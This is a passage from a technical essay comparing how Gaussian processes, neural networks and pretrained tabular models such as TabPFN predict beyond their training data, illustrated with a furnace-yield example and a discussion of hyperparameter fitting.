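This is the cosine of the angle between two arrows drawn from the origin, one to the point (x, σ_b) and the other to (x′, σ_b). As the temperature rises, the arrow tilts towards the horizontal and almost stops turning, so the kernel barely distinguishes one very high temperature from another. In the simplest network of this type, the output layer follows immediately and the kernel is proportional to S. With σ_b = 1, the furnace prediction is

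f(x) = 2.24x / √(x² + 1)

This network predicts a yield of 71 percent at 210 °C and never predicts more than 72.4 percent. Unlike those of the GP with a squared-exponential kernel, its predictions do not return to 50 percent.

A bounded prediction can still be absurd. If the yields of 40 and 60 percent had come from trials at 159 and 161 °C, with temperature on the same scale, the same network's predictions would level off at about 250 percent, because the steep slope between two such close trials raises the plateau.

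To check the theory on networks of ordinary size, Ziomek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic. They placed the normalisation before every hidden layer, only the first or only the last, and ran each test with five random starts. The plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the normalised ones soon levelled off, which was wrong for the straight line. The placement of the normalisation made little difference.

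They also used a table of 45,730 protein structures with nine inputs. The outcome is a distance that measures how closely two structures match. They trained on 90 percent of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and tested on the remaining small proteins and all the larger ones. For comparison, they used XGBoost, a common method that adds up decision trees.

| Model | R² on small proteins | R² on larger proteins |
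|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Normalisation before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Normalisation before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The models were about equally accurate on small proteins, but the normalised networks were much better on large ones. The plain network made more extreme predictions, and its errors grew fastest with surface area. XGBoost can't make predictions far outside the range of its training outcomes, yet it did slightly worse than the plain network, so avoiding extreme predictions can't fully explain the normalised networks' advantage.

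In the other practical test, networks predicted people's ages from photographs. The training photographs carried one of four ethnicity labels, and the test photographs had a fifth, "Others". Over 250 random starts, the average R² on the new group was 0.47 with normalisation before the first hidden layer and 0.42 with normalisation before both. The plain network did clearly worse on this group, although all the networks did about equally well on the four familiar ones. The new group differs from the training set in many features at once, so this test resembles the furnace less than the protein test does.

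The guarantee depends on how the user trains the network. Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalisation have weights that fit the training data as well as possible and still give arbitrarily large predictions elsewhere. The guarantee holds because gradient descent from a random start does not, on average, reach such weights when the network is infinitely wide. It doesn't cover, for example, a network that starts from weights trained on another table. Ziomek and colleagues also point out that continuing a linear trend is sometimes right, and they don't claim that normalisation solves extrapolation.

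### A Gaussian process on network features

It is also possible to combine the two types of model. In deep kernel learning, which Lee, Bahri and colleagues distinguish from their own method, a network turns each input into a list of features φ(x), and a GP uses these features as its inputs:

k(x, x′) = k₀(φ(x), φ(x′))

Here k₀ is an ordinary kernel, such as the squared-exponential. The user trains the network's weights and the kernel's hyperparameters together. The GP gives an exact formula for the error bars, and the network can learn which inputs matter and on what scale.

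Far from the data, the combination behaves like a GP only if the features also move far from those of the trials. Suppose the network has learned a single feature,

φ(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

with x measured from 150 °C again. This feature rises from 0 to 1 between the two trials and stays at 1 at every higher temperature. The GP therefore can't distinguish 210 °C from 170 °C. With a noise variance of 0.01, it predicts a yield of about 60 percent at 210 °C with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

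If the feature were max(0, x), the GP would be the ordinary one, with a standard deviation of 0.99, or about ten percentage points. The two features have the same values at both trials, so the furnace data can't show which is better. A common remedy is to limit how much the network can distort distances between inputs. One of the two most successful methods in the test by Wizgall and colleagues does this. The kernel then widens the error bars again, but the network is less able to ignore irrelevant columns.

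### Finite networks can learn features

The main weakness in the argument is that real networks are not infinitely wide. A finite network can change its features to suit the table, so its kernel changes during training instead of staying fixed as it would at infinite width.

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Advantages of Finite- v.s. Infinite-Width*, Yao, Yacoby and colleagues (2022) compared finite Bayesian networks with the GPs they become at infinite width. They drew 200 functions of one input for each setting, from GPs with several kernels. They fitted both models to each function, using a sampling method for the networks, which had one hidden layer of 2 to 200 units. When the fitted GP's kernel differed from the one that had generated the data, the finite networks often had lower test error. Their advantage was larger when the kernels differed more, and it shrank as the networks got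 wider.

Their explanation is that finite networks give more probability to functions with large waves at some frequencies, so they can adapt to data that are unlikely under the infinite network's prior. When the researchers filtered the high frequencies out of the finite networks' prior, the error rose. This supports the view that the prior matters, since a finite network and its infinite limit have different priors. But it also means that a network's limiting kernel doesn't always describe the network's prior.

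*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, 2020) reports more mixed results. Kernel methods did better than finite fully connected networks but worse than finite convolutional ones, which are designed for images. Weight decay and large learning rates, both common in practice, made finite networks behave differently from their infinite-width limits.

In the furnace example, the predictions of a finite ReLU network without normalisation still eventually follow a straight line beyond the data, but feature learning can change its slope. At 210 °C, the difference between slopes of 0 and 2 matters as much as the choice between a network and a GP.

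### The same prediction with different error bars

The argument also has a gap in how it treats uncertainty. Wide trained networks and a GP with the tangent kernel have the same average prediction, but the spread of predictions across an ensemble of those networks generally differs from the GP's.

The random initial functions f₀ vary according to the kernel k of the untrained network, while training spreads corrections according to a second kernel, Θ. Because the two kernels generally differ, the resulting variation in predictions is not, in general, the posterior of any probabilistic model, as Lee, Xiao and colleagues showed. It is a posterior if the user trains only the last layer, because Θ then equals k.

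*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) points out that all layers contribute to Θ, but the variance of the starting function equals the last layer's contribution alone. The paper therefore adds a fixed random function with the missing variance to each member before training. In the infinite-width limit, the trained members are then samples from the posterior of a GP with kernel Θ. This is the earlier method of giving each member a fixed function g, except that the architecture now determines how g varies. The paper also proves that, in the same limit, the resulting ensemble is more conservative than a standard one.

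The furnace network shows how large the difference can be. With σ_b² = 1, σ_w² = 2, no noise and temperature measured from 160 °C, all the methods below predict a yield of 100 percent at 210 °C.

| Method, at infinite width | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the yield |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian update of the weights | 1.33 | 74 to 126 percent |
| Standard ensemble | 1.39 | 73 to 127 percent |
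| Ensemble with the added random functions | 1.79 | 65 to 135 percent |
| Ensemble whose members all start at f₀ = 0 | 0 | 100 percent exactly |

In the last row, every member learns the same function, because f₀ was the only source of variation. Some users subtract the starting function to make training less erratic, and on this table that would remove the error bar. An engineer who knows only that the model is "a wide ReLU network" therefore can't tell how uncertain its prediction should be.

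### Defaults in practice

A user can make a GP continue a trend and a network level off, but someone who opens a GP package will probably get a stationary kernel and a zero prior mean, as the user who fitted log(x) on the Julia forum did. Ziomek and colleagues note that many network architectures still do not include layer normalisation. Users who keep such settings also choose a prior when they choose a type of model, even if they don't realise it.

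Some defaults are hard to notice. With the Bayesian version of the furnace network, measuring temperature from 150 °C instead of 160 °C leaves the prediction for 210 °C unchanged but reduces its standard deviation from 1.33 to zero. Both trials are then at or above the origin, where the prior allows only straight lines, and two noise-free points determine the line. Random constants in the first layer would weaken this effect because they let the function bend at other temperatures. Moving the origin makes no difference to a GP with a stationary kernel and a constant prior mean.

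The type of model also affects which priors are convenient, since a trend or a cycle is easier to build into a GP than into a network.

### How people extrapolate

Both sides appeal to what looks sensible, and psychologists have measured what people expect. People have a default too, but it is usually a trend. Earlier experiments, reviewed in *The Human Kernel* (Wilson, Dann and colleagues, 2015), found that people who learn a relation from noisy examples tend to fall back on straight lines, especially the line where the output equals the input.

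Wilson and colleagues recruited people online, showed them plots of noise-free curves with no simple formula, and asked them to continue the curves. They then treated the answers as samples from a GP's posterior and inferred the kernel that would produce them.

In one experiment, 20 participants continued a series of functions drawn from a GP whose correlations fade slowly with distance. Their first answers varied widely. By the end of the series they were more confident and closer to the true functions, but they still overestimated how strongly distant points were related. A squared-exponential kernel fitted to the same curves underestimated this because its correlations fade too quickly. In another series, ten participants continued functions with a linear trend multiplied by a more complicated pattern, and they seemed to learn to expect the trend.

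The contrast between people and GPs was clearest when 40 participants extended a sawtooth and a staircase. Many continued the pattern. A GP with a flexible stationary kernel, fitted to the same sawtooth, quickly returned to its prior mean, and one with a squared-exponential kernel learned little of the staircase's structure. But the participants disagreed with one another. The researchers sorted the sawtooth answers into three groups, and some staircase answers jumped up and down much faster than the original.

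In a further experiment, participants saw five data points and seven GP fits, ranging from very smooth to very wiggly, and ranked the fits by plausibility. The researchers collected 200 rankings over four sets of points. The fit with the highest marginal likelihood (the probability of the data averaged over all functions the model allows) received 37 percent of first-place votes. The true function and two smoother fits received 15 to 18 percent each, and the wigglier ones received few. People also penalised very smooth fits less than the marginal likelihood did.

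By this standard, continuing the pattern looks more sensible than returning to the average, and most people shown the two furnace trials would probably draw a rising line. That line could still be inaccurate, because the participants saw curves without labels and had no reason to expect a limit, whereas an engineer knows that a yield can't exceed 100 percent. The experiments also give some support to the argument about priors, since Wilson and colleagues could reproduce many of the human answers with GPs after replacing the standard kernel.

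## The case for networks pretrained on artificial tables

If the prior matters more than the type of model, it makes sense to put more effort into the prior. A third option, besides choosing a kernel or an architecture, is to write a program that generates artificial tables and train one large network to predict hidden outcomes in them. The program then serves as the prior. The engineer downloads the trained network, gives it the furnace table and gets a prediction in one pass, without any fitting. Such a network is called a tabular foundation model, and the best known is TabPFN.

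*Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (2026) traces the idea of pretraining networks on artificial tables to the prior-data fitted networks of Müller and colleagues. The first TabPFN, released in 2022, only sorted rows into classes, and its developers evaluated it on tables of up to 1,000 rows. The second version added regression and extended the range to tables of up to 10,000 rows.

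### How TabPFN makes a prediction

The artificial tables come from random causal graphs. A causal graph is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. As Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, explain for statisticians, each variable gets its value from an equation

Zₖ = fₖ(direct causes of Zₖ, εₖ)

where fₖ is a randomly chosen function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and εₖ is random noise.

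*TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, describes the current procedure for generating artificial tables. The program picks the number of rows and columns and draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects. It fills in the variables that have no causes, then follows the arrows until every variable has a value in every row. It selects some variables as inputs and one as the outcome, so an input may be a cause of the outcome, an effect of it, or neither. Later versions of the program also add missing values, irrelevant columns and outliers, according to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

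The next step is to hide the outcomes in some of the rows. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, receives all the rows, with the hidden outcomes missing. In each of its many layers, it compares every row that lacks an outcome with all the rows that have one and combines information from the best matches. A GP also weights the visible outcomes, but it uses a kernel that the user chose, whereas the transformer learns how to compare rows. Gradient descent adjusts the transformer's parameters to raise the probability it gives to the hidden outcomes. Training the second version took about 130 million artificial tables.

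After pretraining, the weights stay fixed. For a new table, the network treats the real trials as the visible rows and the untried setting as a row with a hidden outcome. For regression, it outputs a histogram. According to the *predictive distribution* page of Prior Labs' documentation, the network gives a probability to each of a fixed set of buckets, which are narrow where outcomes are common and wide in the tails. The mean and any interval can be calculated from the histogram.

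### Why the output is approximately Bayesian

Let φ stand for one random graph together with its functions and noise, and D for the visible rows. If the program is the prior, the correct prediction at a new input x∗ is

p(y | x∗, D) = ∫ p(y | x∗, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

The posterior predictive distribution averages the predictions of all possible processes φ, weighting each by its probability given the visible rows. This average has an exact formula for a GP. Nobody can compute it exactly for random causal graphs, but a network can learn to approximate it from examples.

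Take all the artificial tables whose visible rows match the two furnace trials, and suppose that the hidden outcome at x = 3 is 5 in 70 percent of them and 1 in the other 30 percent. If the network gives probability q to the outcome 5 and the rest to 1, its average log loss on these tables is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, this is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, with a minimum of 0.61 at q = 0.7. The network therefore does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs among the tables that fit the data. Those frequencies are the Bayesian prediction, whose mean here is 3.8, a yield of 88 percent at 210 °C.

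The same holds in general. Write q(y | x∗, D) for the network's output. Then the average loss over everything the program can generate splits into two parts:

E[−log q(y∗ | x∗, D)] = E[H(p)] + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

H(p) is the entropy of the correct prediction, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is even when the right probabilities are known. It does not depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce only the second part, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct prediction and the network's. That part is zero only when the two predictions agree on the tables and inputs that the program generates.

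In practice the match is approximate, because the network has limited size and training time and the average gives little weight to kinds of tables the program rarely produces.

### What the model can continue

The model therefore reliably continues a pattern only if its artificial tables contained it. If the program never produced a curve that rises and then falls, the correct prediction under that prior gives no probability to a yield that peaks at 180 °C.

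The other consequence is that a pretrained network's loss covers only the inputs of the hidden rows, because it is an average over x∗. A GP's formulas, by contrast, apply its prior at every input, including 210 °C. The program's random functions may well have definite values far outside the visible range, but if no hidden row was ever there, training never pushed the network towards the right answer.

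*From Tables to Time* (2025), which adapts the second version of TabPFN to forecasting, attributes the network's failure to extend trends to its pretraining. Pretraining split each table at random, so the hidden outcomes mostly lay within the range of the visible ones. The network therefore learned to interpolate, and its forecasts stayed within or close to the range of past outcomes.

A random split puts some hidden rows outside the visible range, but only slightly. Suppose the program draws 40 visible temperatures and one hidden one evenly from a 20-degree interval. The hidden one is the highest or lowest of the 41 about 5 percent of the time, and then it lies half a degree beyond its nearest neighbour on average. The engineer wants a prediction 40 degrees beyond the data. The limit on outcomes isn't absolute, though. In *TabularMath*, the later TabPFN-2.5's predictions followed outcomes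 above the training range but rarely matched them exactly.

### How preprocessing can hide the distance

Even a network with a suitable prior can't extrapolate if preparing the data removes the information about how far a new point lies beyond the training data. TabPFN-3 averages eight estimators, which are runs of the same network on differently prepared copies of the table. According to Prior Labs' documentation, the standard settings prepare the columns in two ways, each normally used for half of the estimators.

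One is a quantile transform, which replaces each value with its rank among the training values, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Everything above the highest training value becomes 1. The other method subtracts the median, divides by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) to get a number z, and then applies a soft clip,

z / √(1 + (z/B)²)

which never exceeds B. The usual limit is 3.

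The table shows the effect for 40 runs spread evenly between 150 and 170 °C. The last two columns show the gentler versions that Prior Labs offers for extrapolation: a rank that continues in a straight line beyond the data, and a soft clip with a limit of 10.

| Temperature | Rank | Soft clip at 3 | Extended rank | Soft clip at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 °C | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 210 °C | 1.00 | 2.57 | 3.00 | 4.47 |
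| 250 °C | 1.00 | 2.85 | 5.00 | 6.69 |

An estimator that receives only ranks gives 210 °C the same prediction and error bar as 170 °C. This is worse than returning to the average, because the error bar may be as narrow as it is in the middle of the trials. With the usual soft clip, the network receives different inputs for 170 and 210 °C, but almost the same input for 210 and 250 °C.

These transforms are reasonable because they stop a single extreme value from dominating a column, and on most benchmarks the test rows fall inside the training range. But they are poorly suited to the engineer's problem.

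### TabPFN-3 and its extrapolation checkpoint

Prior Labs released TabPFN-3 in May 2026 and changed the artificial tables in ways that should help the model predict beyond the data. The program that generates the tables now includes tasks whose hidden rows are outside the distribution of the visible ones. It also generates tables with a time order, as in real problems where the test rows come after the training rows. Better sine functions are meant to fix the previous version's trouble with fast oscillations. The company says the new tasks move the model "from pure interpolation to extrapolation", and that most tree methods and most other tabular foundation models lack this ability.

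The report supports the claim about extrapolation with one simple example, a plot that compares TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, a tree method like XGBoost. Trees can't continue a trend beyond the data, so CatBoost is easy to beat here. The plot illustrates the behaviour but doesn't measure an average gain over many tables.

Prior Labs' *Model Overview* recommends a separate regression checkpoint, a downloadable file with the network's weights and settings, when test inputs may fall outside the training distribution. Prior Labs' *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows*, the note that came with the files, states that the weights are identical to the standard ones. Only the preprocessing differs, with the extended rank and the looser soft clip replacing the usual pair. The example in the report also uses this preprocessing, so we can't tell from it how much the new artificial tasks contributed by themselves.

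The engineer may therefore get different predictions at 210 °C from the standard TabPFN-3 regressor and the extrapolation checkpoint, even though they are the same network. The checkpoint is the better choice there, but perhaps not elsewhere. PyPI's *TabPFN*, the software's installation page for Python users, describes such variants as experimental and "worse on average".

### TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2

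TabPFN-3.5 followed in September 2026 and is now the default. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), one checkpoint handles regression and classification on tables of up to a million rows. Its artificial tables are much like those of TabPFN-3, but include more cases in which the hidden rows come from a group absent from the visible rows, such as a new hospital.

The new version drops the quantile transform and the soft clip. Instead, each value enters the network in two forms, as a rank within its column and as a number of standard deviations from the column's average. With the 40 furnace runs, 210 °C and 250 °C both have a rank of 1, but their standardised values are about 8.7 and 15.6. The network therefore has information about how far out each setting is. How well it uses a value like 8.7 depends on whether the hidden rows in pretraining were ever that far from the visible ones.

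Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on seven benchmarks, but most of the test rows in those benchmarks resemble the training rows. On a benchmark that includes new groups and later time periods, tuned conventional networks still did better on those two kinds of split in Prior Labs' own results. TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these networks when Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows. The free licence for the weights also does not allow a company to use the predictions in its own commercial decisions, so an engineer at a commercial plant would need a paid licence.

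The main open alternative is *TabICLv2*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Its developers attribute its accuracy partly to a new program for generating varied artificial tables, and have released the code for that program and for the pretraining.

### Error bars from a learned prior

In principle, these models handle uncertainty beyond the data as a GP does, so the histogram widens at 210 °C if the plausible functions disagree there. Prior Labs says in a tutorial that the band between the predicted quantiles widens past the training data. But the width reflects how much the artificial functions diverge, and real furnaces may diverge more or less. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) states more generally that Bayesian optimality and calibration hold only for tasks that the prior covers adequately. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which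 introduces competing models, says the same condition applies to them.

### Objections to a prior nobody can edit

Critics object that users can't check whether a pretrained network's prior covers their problem. A GP's kernel can be written on one line, but the network's prior is spread over millions of artificial tables. Zhang and colleagues found a case where this matters by simulating linear relations with 100 columns. When only a few columns affected the outcome, the second version of TabPFN often predicted better than the lasso, a standard linear method that sets many coefficients to zero. When all 100 columns mattered equally, TabPFN did much worse than ordinary least squares, and extra rows did not help.

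They suspect that the artificial tables contained too few relations of the second kind, but they could not verify this because the tables are proprietary. It is worrying that more rows did not improve the predictions. Ordinary estimation error shrinks as the table grows, but this error comes from the prior, or from how well the network learned to apply it. These tests also stayed within the training range, where the data can reveal the problem, whereas an engineer predicting beyond that range would have no such warning.

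The code of *TabICLv2* is open, so anyone can generate its artificial tables and inspect them, which partly answers this objection. But a generator is still harder to read than a kernel, and reading it does not show what the network learned from the tables.

A related complaint is that a user who knows the relation is linear or periodic can't specify this directly, because TabPFN has no counterpart to a GP's linear or periodic kernel. Changing its prior requires more pretraining, and the original run for TabPFN-3 used more than 8 trillion tokens, the small units developers use to measure training data. The user also can't rely on the model to infer the pattern from the data. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) found that such models failed to continue a damped oscillation.

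Defenders can reply that the model often finds the structure even when the user doesn't specify it, as it did with the sparse linear relations. The developers also advise users to add columns based on their own knowledge. This works well for cycles of known length, as the earlier test with sine and cosine inputs showed, but helps less with trends. For example, taking the logarithm of a temperature column may straighten the relation, but it doesn't change the column's ranks, so the part of the input based on ranks stays the same.

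When the trend is a known line, the engineer can subtract it from the outcomes, have the network predict the remainder, and add the line back, as described earlier for a GP's prior mean. The prediction then follows the trend as long as the network predicts a remainder near zero. As with the GP, the error bar leaves out uncertainty about the slope.

Further training on different artificial tables can also change the prior. Prior Labs made a forecasting version of TabPFN-3 this way, by continuing its training on artificial time series. A research group could do the same for furnaces, using random yield curves that rise and then level off below 100 percent. For a single table with a dozen trials, writing that assumption into a GP is much less work.

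## How noise and regularisation settings change predictions beyond the data

Most of the furnace predictions from the squared-exponential GP have used a length-scale of 20 degrees and a noise variance of 0.01. The engineer has no particular reason to choose either value. Increasing the length-scale to 60 degrees, with the same noise, raises the predicted yield at 210 °C from 53 to 80 percent, more than halfway to the 100 percent that a network predicts if it continues the line through the trials. Networks have settings with similar effects, such as weight decay and the number of training steps.

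### The marginal likelihood

The usual way to set a GP's hyperparameters is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outcomes averaged over all the functions the GP allows. Its logarithm has an exact formula:

log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m) − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

Here n is the number of trials and the vertical bars stand for the determinant. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, interprets the first term as data fit and the second as a complexity penalty. The fit term is strongly negative when the outcomes are surprising under the kernel, for example if two runs at nearly the same temperature gave very different yields. The complexity term is lower for flexible settings, because a GP that allows many different tables gives less probability to each one. In Rasmussen's example, a very short length-scale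 makes the curve pass almost exactly through the data, but a longer one has a higher marginal likelihood.

For the two furnace trials with s² = 1, everything depends on the noise variance and a single correlation, ρ = exp(−1/2ℓ²):

mean = [k(x∗, 1) − k(x∗, 0)] / (1 + σ² − ρ)

log p(y) = −1/(1 + σ² − ρ) − ½ log[(1 + σ²)² − ρ²] − log 2π

The table gives the results for two length-scales and two noise variances.

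| Length-scale | Noise variance | Fit term | Complexity term | Log marginal likelihood | Highest predicted yield | Yield at 210 °C (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0.01 | −2.48 | 0.21 | −4.10 | 64 percent at 181 °C | 53 percent (34 to 72) |
| 60 °C | 0.01 | −15.62 | 1.04 | −16.41 | 81 percent at 220 °C | 80 percent (72 to 89) |
| 20 °C | 1 | −0.72 | −0.64 | −3.20 | 54 percent at 181 °C | 51 percent (31 to 70) |
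| 60 °C | 1 | −0.95 | −0.57 | −3.35 | 52 percent at 220 °C | 52 percent (36 to 68) |

With little noise, the longer length-scale moves the highest prediction from x = 1.54 to about x = 3.5 and raises it from 1.39 to 3.13 in standardised units. A function that normally changes slowly over 60 degrees has just risen by 20 percentage points in 20 degrees, so it continues rising for a long way before it starts to fall. The marginal likelihood is so low because such a steep rise would be very unusual for this function.

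Raising the noise shrinks every predicted mean towards the default by the same factor, because noise appears only in the denominator of the formula for the mean. The highest prediction is still at 181 °C, but its value falls from 1.39 to 0.40.

At the extreme setting of a 200-degree length-scale and no noise, the GP behaves like a straight-line network and predicts a yield of 98.5 percent at 210 °C, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, cite general results showing that the mean of a GP with a very smooth kernel and no noise approaches a polynomial through the data as the length-scale grows without bound. Two trials give a straight line, but twelve would generally give a polynomial of degree eleven, which could rise or fall very steeply beyond the last trial.

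A little noise changes this a lot. With the same 200-degree length-scale and a noise variance of 0.01, the prediction at 210 °C is 66 percent. The effect of noise depends on the size of its variance relative to 1 − ρ, which is only 0.005 here, so a noise variance that hardly matters with a short length-scale can dominate with a long one.

### Signal or noise

The table's two rows for a 20-degree length-scale correspond to different explanations of the same trials. If the noise is low, the higher temperature did raise the yield. If the noise is high, repeated runs at one temperature would scatter by about ten percentage points, so much of the difference in yield could be luck. The log marginal likelihood is −4.10 for low noise and −3.20 for high noise, which means the observed yields are about 2.5 times as probable under high noise. That is weak evidence, and an engineer who knows that the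 furnace is consistent should ignore it.

With the signal variance fixed at 1, shortening the length-scale always raises the marginal likelihood of these two trials, whatever the noise. Software that maximises the marginal likelihood would therefore reach a length-scale of zero with no noise, where the two yields are unrelated and the log marginal likelihood is −2.84. A model with no signal and a noise variance of 1 reaches exactly the same value, so two points can't separate signal from noise. With either model, the engineer could not use temperature to predict yield beyond the two trials.

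If the engineer repeated the 170 °C run and got 60 percent again, the three yields would be about four times as probable under the low-noise setting as under the high-noise one. Repeating the run may therefore be the cheapest way to find out how far to trust the slope.

Larger tables can have the same ambiguity. W3Cschool's *Example*, copied from the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, fits a GP whose marginal likelihood has two peaks. At the first, the length-scale is long and noise accounts for all the variation, while at the second, the length-scale is short, the noise level is low and the function accounts for most of the variation. The second peak is higher, but the software climbs from a starting value and may stop at the first. Williams's *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes* describes such peaks as different interpretations of the data.

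Beyond the last trial, the fit with the short length-scale soon returns to the prior mean, with wide error bars. The fit with the longer length-scale continues a shallow trend for longer, and its error bars widen more slowly. A user who doesn't try several starting values for the optimiser may never find the second fit.

Sometimes the likelihood surface has no unique best point. *NOSTRA* (2025), which presents an optimisation method for sparse and noisy data, shows an example. It treats a table as sparse if it has fewer than ten rows per input, so an engineer who varied temperature and run length would need at least 20 runs to avoid having a sparse table.

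### Error bars that vanish

Maximising the marginal likelihood can also remove the error bars. Suppose both furnace runs had given 60 percent, with the prior mean still at 50 percent and the noise at zero. As the length-scale increased, the fit term would hardly change, while the complexity term would grow without limit. The best length-scale would therefore be infinite, and the GP would predict 60 percent at every temperature with no uncertainty.

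Karvonen and Oates prove that this happens whenever all the outcomes differ from the prior mean by the same constant, even when there are only two outcomes. Their proof covers Matérn kernels, a common family of stationary kernels that allow rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel. They call the estimation problem ill-posed because, near such tables, tiny changes in the outcomes can cause disproportionately large changes in the predictive distribution.

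Nearly constant outcomes can cause trouble too. When two runs yield 60 and 61 percent, the best length-scale for the squared-exponential GP is about 200 degrees. The 95 percent interval at 210 °C then runs only from 61.8 to 63.4 percent, even though both runs were at much lower temperatures.

A trend in the prior mean can have the same effect. The line through the original two trials fits them exactly, so the best length-scale is again infinite. The earlier calculation with this prior mean gave a standard deviation of ten percentage points at 210 °C only because it fixed the length-scale at 20 degrees. Karvonen and Oates prove that estimating the trend from the data does not prevent the problem, nor does estimating the signal variance or using leave-one-out cross-validation instead of the marginal likelihood.

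The problem becomes well-posed if we assume some noise, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Karvonen and Oates found numerically that the best length-scale can still be infinite if the assumed noise is large enough. In the furnace example with two yields of 60 percent and a noise variance of 0.01, the best length-scale is infinite, and the GP's standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points at every temperature, including 210 °C.

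Many packages also put a lower limit on the noise variance. The GP in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* used scikit-learn's default settings, which keep the noise variance above 10⁻⁵ times the variance of the outcomes. The smallest noise standard deviation is then √10⁻⁵, or 0.0032 in standardised units. An 80 percent interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the mean, so it is at least 0.008 wide.

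For the furnace, this floor is less than a tenth of a percentage point and makes no practical difference, but it matters for computer simulations, whose outcomes have no noise. As the tables grew, the GP's errors fell below the floor and its intervals contained too many of the true values. When the researchers lowered the floor to 10⁻¹² in a separate test, the interval shrank to about 0.00001.

On small tables, intervals that are too narrow are more dangerous than intervals that are too wide. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* includes a buckling problem with four inputs, some of them categorical. With 40 training rows and little noise, a GP with default settings had a typical error of 0.17 standard deviations of the outcome, but its 95 percent intervals were only 0.044 wide on average. TabPFN-2.5 was less accurate, with a typical error of 0.42, but its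 intervals were 0.66 wide on average. With 160 rows, the GP's error fell to 0.016 and its intervals were much more reasonable. All of these predictions were inside the training range. The GP's intervals were probably too narrow because they were based on a single estimate of its hyperparameters, with no allowance for error in that estimate.

### Priors on the hyperparameters

The standard remedy is to put a prior distribution on the hyperparameters. The user can then maximise the marginal likelihood times the prior, as *NOSTRA* does, or average the predictions over all plausible settings.

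Averaging over noise settings widens the error bars when their predictions differ. Suppose the engineer considers the low-noise and high-noise settings equally likely before the trials, with a length-scale of 20 degrees in both. After the trials, the marginal likelihoods imply probabilities of 29 percent for the low-noise setting and 71 percent for the high-noise one. At 180 °C, the low-noise GP predicts 64 percent with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the high-noise GP predicts 54 percent with a standard deviation of 8. The averaged prediction is 57 percent, and its standard deviation, which includes the difference between the two predictions, is also about 8.

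On a small table, the prior has a large influence. *Influence of Prior Distributions on Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Inference* (Mutoh and Heo, 2025) compared six priors on the length-scale, mostly taken from the defaults or manuals of popular packages. The study used four artificial functions with ten training rows per input, repeated each test 100 times, and averaged over settings drawn by a random sampler. Accuracy and coverage both depended strongly on the prior. On a function with eight inputs, two of the priors favoured short length-scales, which made predictions less accurate and intervals wider.

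They also predicted the electric potential in an air-filled frame. With an inverse-gamma prior, the 95 percent intervals had nearly the right coverage under one version of the sampler and only about 40 percent under another. The two versions differ in how they propose the next length-scale to try, which shouldn't affect the answer if the sampler runs long enough. An engineer who averages over hyperparameters therefore also needs to check that the sampler has converged.

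Some default priors depend on the units of the inputs. One of the six allows only values between 0 and 1 for θ in the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/θ), so the length-scale can't exceed 0.71. If the engineer enters temperatures in steps of 20 °C, the limit is 14 °C. If the engineer enters them in degrees, the limit is 0.7 °C, and even 171 °C is more than one length-scale from the trial at 170 °C.

The right length-scale also depends on the number of columns. If a table has d independent, standardised columns, the squared distance between two rows averages 2d. With a length-scale of 1 for all columns, two rows at that distance have a correlation of exp(−d), which is 0.37 for one column and about two in a billion for 20. A GP with that setting would return to its default even among the trials. Increasing the length-scale in proportion to √d keeps the correlation at 0.37. *ALABI* (2026), a method for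 speeding up Bayesian inference, uses a penalty by Hvarfner and colleagues that favours longer length-scales as the number of inputs grows.

Another option is to choose the length-scale without looking at the outcomes. Cho and colleagues do this because the length-scale and the noise can trade off against each other, which makes the best length-scale hard to determine. They choose the length-scale that makes the kernel values between rows vary the most, so that the rows are neither all alike nor all unrelated. They then fit only the noise variance by marginal likelihood. This is stable, but the length-scale reflects the spacing of the trials, which may be unrelated to how quickly a furnace responds to heat.

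For a furnace, the best source of a prior is probably the engineer. An engineer who knows that yields rarely change much within 5 degrees but often change a lot within 50 can write a prior that puts most of its weight between those two values. Karvonen and Oates rightly object that such a prior largely determines the estimate and is hard to automate, but two trials are too few to determine the estimate from the data alone.

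### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to a network's training error, so training minimises

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ θⱼ²

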